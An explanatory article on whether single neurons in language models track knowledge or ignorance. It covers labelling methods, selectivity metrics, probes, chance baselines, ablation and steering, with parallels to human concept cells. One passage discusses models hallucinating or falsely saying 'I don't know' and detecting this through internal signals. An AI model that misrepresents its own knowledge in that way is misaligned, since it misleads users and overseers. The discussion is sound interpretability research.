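# Neurons for Knowledge and Ignorance in Language Models

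## What would it mean for a neuron to stand for knowledge or ignorance?

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on one. Researchers can read the numbers a model computes as it runs, and they use them to look for single components whose activity correlates with knowledge or ignorance. Such a component might respond to words about knowing, to what a person in a story knows, or to whether the model itself has an answer to the question it was asked. The last possibility matters in practice because language models often hallucinate, which means they give fluent answers that are false or unsupported.

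### From tokens to neurons

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The question "Which sport did Michael Jordan play?" is seven or eight tokens. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, which many papers call the feed-forward network). Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "Jordan" can come to hold something about the "Michael" before it. The MLP block then works on each token's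 vector separately. *Weight Patching* (2026), a paper on locating the source of a model's behaviour, treats both attention and MLP neurons as adding terms to one shared space. Because these terms are summed, the contribution of a single component is well defined.

The MLP block multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, the hidden layer. It passes the entries through a nonlinear function, then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. A neuron is one entry of the hidden layer, measured after the nonlinear function and before the second matrix. The hidden layer typically has four times as many entries as the residual stream, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). At that ratio, a model whose residual stream has 4,096 entries per token has 16,384 neurons in each block,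 or about half a million across 32 layers.

Write $x$ for the residual-stream vector at one token, after a rescaling step that precedes the block. In the older design, neuron $j$ has a vector of input weights $k_j$ and a constant $b_j$, and its activation is

$$a_j = \phi(x \cdot k_j + b_j),$$

where $\phi$ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Most current models use a gated variant called SwiGLU; *Prox* (2026), a paper on making these blocks cheaper to run, lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Here each neuron has two vectors of input weights, $g_j$ for the gate and $u_j$ for the signal that the gate lets through:

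$$a_j = \mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot g_j)\,(x \cdot u_j), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In both designs the neuron then adds

$$\Delta_j = a_j\, w_j$$

to the residual stream, where $w_j$ is row $j$ of the matrix that projects back. The output of the block is the sum of these terms over all its neurons, plus a constant vector in models that have one. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines a neuron and its contribution in the same way.

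Training fixes $w_j$, so only the number $a_j$ changes from token to token. Suppose that at "Jordan" the gate product $x \cdot g_j$ is 3 and the other product is 2. SiLU turns the 3 into about 2.86, and multiplying by 2 gives an activation of about 5.7. If the gate product is −3 instead, the activation is about −0.3, and the neuron adds almost nothing. If the gate product is 3 but the other product is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds the same vector with the opposite sign, which a ReLU neuron cannot do. In a gated model, one neuron could in principle push the output one way for familiar names and the other way for unfamiliar ones, and a search for high activations alone would miss one of these two effects.

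*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed an influential interpretation of this arithmetic. A neuron's input weights act as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector acts as a value, which the paper conjectured represents the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. On this reading, a neuron might match text about Michael Jordan's career and write a vector that makes "basketball" more likely.

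### The grandmother cell

The idea that one cell could stand for one concept is older than language models, and its best-known version began as a joke. *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) traces it to a course that Jerry Lettvin taught at MIT around 1969. Lettvin told his students about an imaginary neurosurgeon who had found some 18,000 brain cells that responded only to a mother, even when she was shown upside down or in caricature. The surgeon destroyed all of these cells in the brain of Portnoy, a Philip Roth character preoccupied with his mother. Afterwards Portnoy remembered a red dress moving about the house but not who wore it. He still understood what a mother was but had lost the concept of his own. After this operation, the surgeon went on to study grandmother cells.

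Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, had proposed much the same thing in earnest in 1967, under the name "gnostic" neurons. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells in the visual system respond to more specific patterns at each stage, and Konorski reasoned that the series might end in cells for faces, hands or places. Both Lettvin's story and the later definition that Gross gives allow many cells to respond to the same grandmother, so losing one or two would do no harm. Textbooks mostly used the grandmother cell as a foil for the opposite theory, ensemble coding, in which each cell responds to many things and only the pattern across a group of cells identifies grandmother.

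Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, argues that nobody ever defined "grandmother cell" precisely enough to test the idea properly. It was unclear whether the cell would respond to one particular grandmother or to any grandmother, and whether it would respond only to the sight of her or also to her voice or the smell of her house. Claims about a neuron for "knowledge" risk being similarly too imprecise to test properly.

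### Concept cells in the human brain

Recordings from patients with epilepsy revived the idea. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight people whose seizures did not respond to drugs. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, choosing the sites only for clinical reasons. The electrodes were in the hippocampus, the amygdala and neighbouring parts of the medial temporal lobe, a region the brain needs for forming memories. In a screening session, patients saw an average of about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, each six times for one second. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different views of each person or thing whose picture had set off a response.

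The electrodes picked up 993 signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from small groups of cells whose electrical spikes the researchers could not separate. Of these signals, 132 responded to at least one picture, counting only responses with at least two spikes and activity more than five standard deviations above the baseline. These 132 responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures.

The researchers used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) to measure how far a response followed the person rather than the particular photograph. AUROC is the probability that a random picture of Jennifer Aniston, for example, draws a stronger response than a random picture of something else; 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. They repeated the calculation for 99 sets of randomly chosen pictures and counted a response as invariant only if the real set scored higher than all 99. Fifty-one of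 the 132 passed, with a median AUROC of 0.94. One cell in the hippocampus fired to all seven pictures of Aniston on her own and hardly at all to the other 80, including those that showed her with Brad Pitt. Another fired to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry in her Catwoman costume and the letters of her name. Eight of the 132 responded to a written name as well as to the pictures, which no shared visual feature can explain.

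Some findings bear more directly on knowledge. One patient mistook pictures of the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a group of cells in that patient's hippocampus responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". The two buildings presumably looked alike to the patient, so this case alone could reflect their shape. But Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describe experiments in which the same picture was shown very briefly, for the same length of time, and such cells fired only when the patient recognised it. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (2025) notes that other neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus signal whether a stimulus is new or familiar. These neurons are a closer parallel to a neuron for "known" or "unknown" than the Aniston cell is.

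These findings do not show that the brain keeps one cell per concept, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected that conclusion. Eight of their 51 invariant signals responded to two different people or things. A half-hour session can test only a tiny share of what a person can recognise, so a cell that picks out Aniston among 87 pictures may also respond to many things that were not shown. If only one of the roughly one billion cells in the medial temporal lobe stood for Aniston, a session that records about 47 signals would almost never include it, so finding such a cell suggests that many others respond to her too. Rey and colleagues report an estimate, based on response rates, that fewer than a million cells help represent a given concept and that each cell helps represent 50 to 150 people or objects. They treat these figures as upper bounds, partly because the patients saw things they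 knew well and partly because a set of about 100 pictures will miss the most selective cells.

Newer recordings have similar limits. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, tracked 1,415 signals in 17 patients and found 339 that responded to at least one picture. They set aside 25 that responded to more than one. Of the remaining 314 signals, 86 also responded to the matching written name. They add that any of the unresponsive cells might have counted as a concept cell if the patients had seen the right concept.

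Researchers also dispute what such a cell represents. The Aniston cell responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, but not to other members of the cast. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) interpret this as an association that the patient had formed through experience. A rival account is that some of these cells respond to faces that look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study behind it showed each picture only once, used a lenient threshold of two standard deviations, and found responses after 438 milliseconds, which is late for visual perception. They are defending Quian Quiroga's own line of work, but more repetitions and a stricter threshold would test their first two objections.

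Researchers who study a language model avoid several of these limits. They can record every neuron at once and run millions of texts through the model. They can also do for real what the surgeon did in Lettvin's story, by setting chosen neurons to zero and observing what changes, which is called ablation. They still have to work out what a neuron stands for, and superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, can make this harder.

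### Four things that a neuron could track

Before the 2005 study, Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded a cell that responded only to pictures of Michael Jordan. Suppose a language model had a similar neuron. A researcher asks the model which sport Michael Jordan played, then asks the same question about Michael Dorvane, a player who does not exist. The neuron is active for Jordan and inactive for Dorvane, so it separates known from unknown on this pair. But it responds only to Jordan, and would be inactive for Serena Williams, whose sport the model can also name. Testing many names would expose the mistake of treating it as a knowledge neuron, but would not settle which of at least four things "knowledge" refers to.

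A neuron may respond to knowing as a topic, activating on phrases like "knows", "is unaware" or "nobody can say", much as another neuron might respond to words about cooking. "The reporter knows which sport Michael Jordan played" would activate it, and so would the same sentence about Dorvane. The bare question would not activate it for either player, because it contains no such words.

What a person in the text knows can differ from what the model knows. In the lines "Ana coached Michael Dorvane for six years. A stranger asks her which sport he played," Ana knows the answer and the model does not. If the question is instead about Michael Jordan, and the text says Ana has never heard of him, the model knows the answer and Ana does not. In both cases, the activation of a neuron for another person's knowledge should depend on whether Ana knows the answer.

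The activation of a neuron for the model's own ability to answer should not depend on Ana. It would respond one way to Jordan, Williams and every other athlete whose sport the model can recall, and another way to Dorvane. Ability also depends on the question, because a model may recall Jordan's sport but not who taught him mathematics at school. A neuron that responds to every famous name, whatever the question, tracks familiarity, which often accompanies the ability to answer but is different from it.

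Finally, a neuron may track the act of answering or abstaining. It would activate when the model starts to write "I don't know", whatever the reason. A model told to decline every question will also decline the one about Jordan, and a model that hallucinates will name a sport for Dorvane.

| Input and reply | Words about knowing? | Does Ana know? | Can the model answer? | Does the model answer? |
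|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about Jordan; "Basketball" | no | – | yes | yes |
| Question about Dorvane; "I don't know" | no | – | no | no |
| Question about Dorvane; "Tennis" | no | – | no | yes |
| Question about Jordan, with an instruction to decline; "I don't know" | no | – | yes | no |
| Ana has never heard of Jordan; "Basketball" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Ana coached Dorvane for six years; "I don't know" | no | yes | no | no |

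In the first two rows, ability and act change together, so a neuron that separates those two cases could be tracking either. Ability and act don't match in the made-up answer "Tennis" or the instructed refusal, so those cases can help distinguish which one the neuron tracks.

The term "knowledge neuron" has a separate meaning in the research literature, where it refers to a neuron that supposedly stores one fact, as in the key-value reading above. A neuron that stored Jordan's sport would help produce the word "basketball" but would play no part in answering a question about Serena Williams. A neuron for the model's own ability would instead track whether an answer is available.

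A language model can hallucinate for two reasons. Suppose it tells a user that Michael Dorvane, an invented person, played tennis. The model may have had no internal signal that distinguished Dorvane from a real athlete, in which case developers would have to train one into it. Or it may have had a signal for "unknown" that had too little effect on the reply, in which case developers could strengthen that effect, or monitor the signal and warn the user. The second case also bears on honesty, because a confident answer misrepresents the model's state if an internal signal marks the question as one it cannot answer. Saying "I don't know" also misrepresents that state if the answer was available. To detect either misrepresentation, researchers need a unit that tracks whether the model can answer, separately from what it replies. A unit that tracked only refusals could not distinguish false ones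 from true ones.

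## How is a selective neuron found, and how is its selectivity tested?

To find a neuron that tracks whether a model can answer a question, researchers first sort questions into those the model can answer and those it cannot. They record every neuron's activation on both groups, score how well each neuron separates them, and then change the most promising neurons to test whether the model's replies depend on them. A sorting mistake affects all the later steps, because a neuron can score well by tracking the mistake rather than whether the model can answer.

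### Deciding what the model knows

A single reply is weak evidence of knowledge, because each token is usually chosen partly at random. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) therefore asked a model each trivia question 30 times and used the share of correct answers to measure whether it knew the answer. They sampled at temperature 1, which draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities. A question answered correctly 20 times scored 0.67, and when they needed a yes-or-no label, they counted any score above 0.5 as known. They then fine-tuned their models (trained them further) to predict this label from the question alone. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Fine-tuning changed the whole model, so this result does not establish that a usable signal was there beforehand.

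Labels based on repeated sampling can count lucky guesses as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that names numbers at random will be right about three times in four. The labels may also reflect how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what this model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, and each predicted its own score somewhat better than the other's.

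A wrong answer does not always mean that a model is ignorant. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) had three models of seven to nine billion parameters answer each general-knowledge question six times. They generated one answer by always taking the most probable token and the other five with some randomness. They labelled a question as a case of ignorance if all six answers were wrong and as known if all six were correct. They left out the rest, which gives cleaner groups, but a neuron that separates these extremes may do much worse on questions the model gets right half the time. They also accepted only an exact match within five tokens, so a correct answer worded differently counted as wrong.

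They then asked the known questions again under different prompts. The mildest prompt told the model to be factual and precise. Under this prompt, Gemma-2-9B answered "pentagon" when asked about a solid with five flat faces, which it had earlier correctly called a pentahedron. The harshest prompt put three questions with false answers before the real one. The models got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, question set and prompt. Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any issues in the text corrected 9% to 51% of these errors, but at most 3.2% of the errors from ignorance.

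Errors that a model makes despite having the correct answer stored help distinguish neurons that track knowledge from neurons that track a coming mistake. A neuron that tracks stored knowledge should activate similarly whether the model answers "pentahedron" or "pentagon", while one that tracks a coming mistake should activate differently. Researchers cannot tell the two apart if they sort questions only by whether the model answered correctly.

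Work on newer models has split the idea of knowledge further. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, ask each question $q$ eight times and compute

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

where $c_q$ and $i_q$ count the correct and incorrect replies. For a fact $f$ they write two prompts, $E_f$, that repeat the Wikipedia passage containing the fact and stop just before the answer or end in a question about it. They also write four ordinary questions, $Q_f$, with two phrasings in each direction: "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" run in opposite directions. Their definitions are

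$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5; \qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5.$$

By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but could not recall 25–33% of the facts without first writing out some reasoning. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. A recent model may therefore have stored a real fact that is labeled "unknown" but be unable to recall it from that particular question. A neuron that separates facts by such labels would track how easily the model recalls a fact, not whether it has stored it.

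Invented entities avoid this difficulty because there is nothing to recall. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 of them by recombining pieces of real names. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", using parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule". They also invented events, such as the "Battle for Wagner". They discarded every candidate that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A web search still flagged 4.6% of a subset as existing, but removing these did not change their findings.

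Invented names may be an imperfect substitute for real names that a model does not know. Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer about invented, rare and common concepts, across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type. The rates for invented concepts correlated more strongly with those for rare concepts (0.78) than with those for common ones (0.31). But two human raters judged the invented entities less specific than rare real ones, and some, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital", read oddly. A neuron could separate real from invented names by responding to odd wording. Rare real names that the model can recall nothing about would be a fairer test, provided they read as naturally as the known ones.

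Familiarity can also be mistaken for knowledge. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, addressed this by teaching models fictional facts and then testing whether the models could report which questions about those facts they could answer. The same technique could supply labels for a neuron search. Researchers could teach a model a random half of a set of invented facts, so that chance alone decides which facts it has had the opportunity to learn. Other studies label a whole person, film or city as known when the model can recall facts about it, so their labels do not distinguish between questions about the same entity.

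### Scoring one neuron

Once the labels exist, researchers record each neuron's activation at a fixed position, such as the last token of the question. Write $a_j(x)$ for the activation of neuron $j$ on prompt $x$, and suppose there are $n_+$ known and $n_-$ unknown prompts. The simplest inspection is to sort the prompts by activation and read the top of the list. If $T_K$ is the set of the $K$ highest prompts, the share that belong to the known class is

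$$P_K = \frac{1}{K}\,\bigl|\{x \in T_K : x \text{ is known}\}\bigr|.$$

The top of the list can suggest what a neuron responds to, but it leaves out the known prompts on which the neuron stayed silent. The difference of means uses all the prompts:

$$d_j = \bar a_{j,+} - \bar a_{j,-},$$

where the bars denote the average activation on known and on unknown prompts. A neuron with large activations can have a large difference while its two groups overlap almost completely, so researchers often divide $d_j$ by the spread within the groups.

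A class selectivity index compares the difference with the overall level of activity. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted theirs from neuroscience:

$$S_j = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the average activation on the class that activates the neuron most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average on all the others. With ReLU neurons the index runs from 0, for equal averages, to 1, for a neuron that is active on one class only. It breaks down in gated models, where activations can be negative. A neuron that averages 0.3 on known prompts and −0.2 on unknown ones gets $0.5/0.1 = 5$, far outside the scale. *Feature contamination* (2024), a study of why neural networks fail to generalise, uses a version with absolute values:

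$$S'_j = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu}{|\mu_{\max}| + |\mu| + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all classes and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The same neuron now scores $0.25/0.35$, or about 0.71.

AUROC ignores the size of activations and uses only their order. Here it is the share of known–unknown pairs in which the known prompt scores higher, with ties worth half:

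$$\mathrm{AUROC}_j = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{known}}\ \sum_{x'\in\,\text{unknown}} \Bigl(\mathbf 1[a_j(x) > a_j(x')] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[a_j(x) = a_j(x')]\Bigr).$$

An AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it means the neuron's activation is reliably higher on unknown prompts. AUROC is also less misleading than plain accuracy when one class is much larger than the other. Park and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash whether it knew the answers to trivia questions and, separately, asked it the questions. It answered yes for 96% of the questions and got 93% right, and its yes-or-no answers matched its results on 91%. If it had answered yes every time, the match would have been 93%, but the AUROC would have been exactly 0.5.

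To use a neuron as a detector, someone must also choose a threshold. Let TP be the number of known prompts above it, FP the number of unknown prompts above it, FN the known prompts below it and TN the unknown prompts below it. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}.$$

Precision is the share of prompts flagged as known that really are known, and recall is the share of known prompts that the detector flags. Informedness is recall plus specificity minus 1, so it is 0 for a detector that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

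Two imaginary neurons, each tested on 100 known and 100 unknown prompts, show how much these measures can differ. A "burst" neuron has an activation of 10 on five known prompts and 0 on all the others. An "offset" neuron is always active, averaging about 11 on known prompts and about 10 on unknown ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group.

| Measure | Burst neuron | Offset neuron |
|---|---|---|
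| Known share of the top five prompts | 100% | about 100% |
| Difference of means | 0.5 | 1 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Precision at the best threshold | 100% | about 95% |
| Recall at the best threshold | 5% | about 95% |

The selectivity index puts the burst neuron far ahead, yet it misses 95 of the 100 known prompts.

The same conflict appears in real units. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to 5,210 hidden units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, using 721,536 images that it had classified correctly. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 of them had a single class making up more than 90% of their 60 most activating images. One of these 14 units had an index of 0.9, and 97%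 of its top 60 images were Monarch butterflies. A threshold high enough to exclude every other kind of image would include only 8% of the Monarchs, and no other unit they examined did better. In another unit, 59 of the top 60 images were Monarchs, but the unit had zero activation for 72 of the 1,241 Monarch images shown to the network. Gale and colleagues conclude that none of these units should be called an "object detector", although they accept that where to draw the line is a matter of terminology.

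The unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, also responded to Monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above its best threshold were not Monarchs, but by their own counts the share can be at most about 98%. With a score of 0.91, at most 9% of the roughly 720,000 other images, or about 65,000, can be above the threshold, alongside at most 1,241 Monarchs. Either way, nearly all the images above the threshold were false positives, because Monarchs made up less than two images in a thousand.

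The same arithmetic applies to neurons in language models, which compute an activation at every token. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of the tokens that express some concept and on 2% of all others. On a balanced test set, 98% of its alarms would be right. Now suppose the concept occurs in one token per thousand of ordinary text. A million tokens contain 1,000 positives, of which the neuron catches 950, and 999,000 negatives, of which it fires on 19,980. The chance that an alarm is right is

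$$\frac{950}{950 + 19{,}980} \approx 4.5\%.$$

The neuron could fire on only about one negative in a thousand if half of its alarms were to be correct. Its AUROC is the same in both settings, and equals 0.965 if the neuron is either on or off. Whether the low precision matters depends on how the neuron is used. If a developer reads it only once per question, and perhaps one question in ten is unanswerable, 84% of its alarms would be correct.

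### Probes that choose among neurons

Scoring neurons one at a time overlooks combinations, so researchers also train probes on many neurons together. A sparse probe is a linear classifier with a penalty on the size of its weights. With $y_i = 1$ for a known prompt and $-1$ for an unknown one, and $a(x_i)$ for the list of all activations, training finds the weights $v$ and constant $b$ that minimise

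$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Bigl(1 + e^{-y_i\,(b + v\cdot a(x_i))}\Bigr) + \lambda\sum_j |v_j|.$$

The first term is small when the probe classifies correctly with confidence. The second, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the size of each weight. A neuron gets a weight of exactly zero if using it would reduce the classification error by less than it would increase the penalty, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer neurons with nonzero weights. The search for "H-Neurons", which are associated with hallucination, uses this kind of probe. If two neurons carry almost the same information, the probe may keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily, so a neuron's absence from the list is poor evidence that it is uninformative.

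The ranking of the surviving neurons is also less informative than it looks. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) note that researchers commonly use the same probe to rank neurons and to judge the ranking, so a strong probe can make a poor ranking look good. They studied grammatical properties such as tense and gender in M-BERT, a multilingual model that represents each word with 768 numbers per layer. They call these numbers neurons, though they are entries of the residual stream, not of an MLP's hidden layer. They compared rankings from a linear probe, from a probe that assumes bell-shaped activations, and from differences of means alone. They then tested each ranking with both probes, using random and reversed rankings as baselines.

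Almost half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer followed the expected order, in which every ranking beat a random one and the random one beat every reversed ranking. In the others, one probe with a random or even a reversed ranking outperformed the other probe with its own best ranking. This was partly due to memorisation. When Antverg and Belinkov assigned random labels to words, the bell-curve probe learned them more readily than the linear probe did. A probe for knowledge could similarly memorise that "Michael Jordan" is a known name, so its test set should contain only names absent from its training data.

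### The best of 458,752 useless neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. Suppose none of them carries any information about 100 known and 100 unknown prompts. Their AUROCs would still scatter around 0.5, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}} = \sqrt{\frac{201}{120{,}000}} \approx 0.041.$$

If the neurons were independent, about 3,300 would score above 0.6 by luck. The highest of 458,752 draws from a bell curve is typically 4.6 to 4.7 standard deviations above the average, so the best useless neuron would score about 0.69. A researcher who reported only that neuron would appear to have a very strong result, because a neuron chosen in advance would reach 0.69 by luck only about twice in a million tries.

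To correct for this, researchers can choose neurons on one set of prompts and score them on another. On 200 fresh prompts, a neuron that came first by luck would usually score between 0.42 and 0.58, while a neuron with real information would keep most of its score. Neurons in a real network are not independent, so the figure of 0.69 is only a guide. To find how high the best neuron would score by chance in a given model, researchers can shuffle the labels, find the best neuron again, and repeat this many times. If the best neuron under the true labels does not beat nearly all of those found with shuffled labels, its score is not good evidence of selectivity. Quian Quiroga and colleagues used random sets of pictures for a similar purpose when they tested the Aniston cell.

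Beating chance is only weak evidence that a neuron is specialized. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) reports simulations of brain-like networks with random connections. Depending on the network, between 14% and 82% of the cells had an AUROC outside the range that shuffled labels produced, although the average distance from 0.5 was only 0.04. Weak selectivity can arise without a special mechanism because random connections can pass on differences already present in a network's input. The same can happen in a language model if known and unknown names differ in length or frequency. A careful study therefore uses not only shuffled labels but also neurons drawn at random from the same layers and, ideally, a copy of the model with random weights. If a probe works almost as well on ten random neurons as on the chosen ten, the information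 is widespread and the chosen neurons are just convenient places to read it.

### Changing one thing at a time

A neuron can pass all these checks for the wrong reason, since famous names differ from obscure ones in much more than whether the model can answer. A minimal pair is meant to remove such differences. "The reporter knows which sport Jordan played" and "The reporter forgot which sport Jordan played" differ in one word, and a researcher can read the neuron at the last token of each. With $m$ such pairs, the average difference is

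$$D_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(a_j(x_i^{+}) - a_j(x_i^{-})\bigr).$$

If the factor has no effect, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so randomly flipping the signs of the differences many times shows how large $D_j$ could be by chance. The pairs should also use many different verbs, because a neuron that responds only to the word "forgot" may otherwise be mistaken for one that responds to the factor.

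Varying only what the model knows is harder. Replacing "nuclear" with "entermolecule" keeps the rest of a question fixed but also introduces a word that is new to the model. Simhi and colleagues changed the prompt around a question so that the answer went from right to wrong while the stored fact stayed in place. This changes only the outcome, so the activation of a neuron for stored knowledge should stay the same. To vary knowledge alone, researchers need names that look alike and differ only in what the model has learned about them. Randomly assigned fictional facts would help with this. Studies of abstention can likewise match the templates of answerable and unanswerable questions, so that the wording does not reveal which is which.

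### From correlation to use

Selectivity only establishes that a neuron's activation goes along with a label, and later layers may ignore it. To estimate a neuron's effect on the output, researchers can use integrated gradients. They choose a number $F$ that summarises the output, such as the probability of the right answer, and imagine turning the neuron up from zero to its actual activation $a_j$ in $m$ small steps. At each step they compute the gradient, which is how steeply $F$ changes as the activation changes, and then multiply the average gradient by $a_j$:

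$$\mathrm{IG}_j = \frac{a_j}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\bigl(\tfrac{k}{m}a_j\bigr)}{\partial a_j}.$$

If the right answer has a probability of 0.3 with the neuron at zero and 0.5 with the neuron at its actual value, the score is close to 0.2. A single gradient at the actual value could miss this increase, because the curve may have flattened there. For one neuron, setting it to zero and running the model again gives the same quantity more directly. The method saves work when researchers scale up all 14,336 neurons of a layer together, since $m$ gradient calculations yield a score for every neuron.

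The choice of $F$ can determine which neurons score highest. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, note that a neuron may raise the probability of right and wrong answers alike. For multiple-choice questions, they therefore used the probability of the right option relative to the three wrong ones. They also summed each neuron's scores over three versions of every question, with the options in a different order each time, to reduce the effect of lucky guesses. They call neurons with strongly positive scores "good" and those with strongly negative scores, which suppress the right answer, "bad". In a search for ignorance, a neuron that suppresses answers would be "bad" in this sense, so a researcher who ranked only positive scores would miss it.

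Ablation and steering test the effect by intervention. In ablation, researchers fix the activation at a constant $c$ and measure how much the model's average error $L$ grows:

$$E_j = L(a_j \leftarrow c) - L.$$

The constant is usually zero or the neuron's average, and the two can give different results. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did significantly more damage in an image network than fixing them at zero. In steering, researchers raise or lower the activation instead. Li and colleagues doubled the activations of good neurons and silenced bad ones to improve a model's answers, then did the reverse to make them worse. They found the neurons using five examples per task and tested the effect on 100 others, which guards against relying on neurons that scored well only by chance.

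Antverg and Belinkov's experiments illustrate how much can depend on the type of intervention. They steered the top-ranked entries of M-BERT's word vectors towards the average for another grammatical value:

$$h_S \leftarrow h_S + \alpha\,(\bar h_{S,\text{new}} - \bar h_{S,\text{old}}),$$

where $S$ is the chosen set and $\alpha$ gives higher-ranked entries a larger push. A change of "makes" to "made" counted as a success for tense, while "prepared" did not, because the verb itself had changed. Steering 50 entries for Spanish gender in an early layer made 49% of the model's predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions were the right word with the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 entries to zero made only 1% wrong and never changed the gender alone. In that layer, they could usually set about 400 of the 768 entries to zero without affecting the output.

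In the controls, steering entries from a random ranking sometimes raised the error rate a little, and steering entries from the bottom of a ranking had no effect. Ranking by differences of means usually found the most effective entries to steer, although it had been mediocre at selecting entries for probes. So the information that a probe can read most easily is not always the information that the model uses.

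A claim about knowledge needs similar controls. Suppose steering ten neurons makes a model write "I don't know" to 40% of questions it used to answer. If steering ten random neurons from the same layers equally strongly raises the rate to 38%, the intervention has probably just disrupted the model. Researchers should repeat the random draw many times and check that the model's grammar and unrelated skills are intact. They should also steer the original neurons in the opposite direction. If those neurons control abstention, the model might be expected to give more answers, including made-up ones.

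### When selective units do not matter

Some of the most selective units in image networks can be removed with little damage. Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity index with the damage its removal caused. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In a network trained on small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. The results were similar when they replaced the index with mutual information, which also counts information a unit carries about several classes.

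However, removing one unit can understate its role if other units carry the same signal and compensate for its absence. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by controlling selectivity during training. They subtracted $\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$ from the usual training loss, where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity index across the network, so a positive $\alpha$ encourages selective units and a negative one discourages them.

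In a network trained on 200 kinds of object, discouraging selectivity cut the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A smaller network lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about two percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and at the highest strength the first network's accuracy fell to about 25%. Discouraging selectivity in single units also reduced it in combinations of units, so the selectivity had not merely moved from one to the other.

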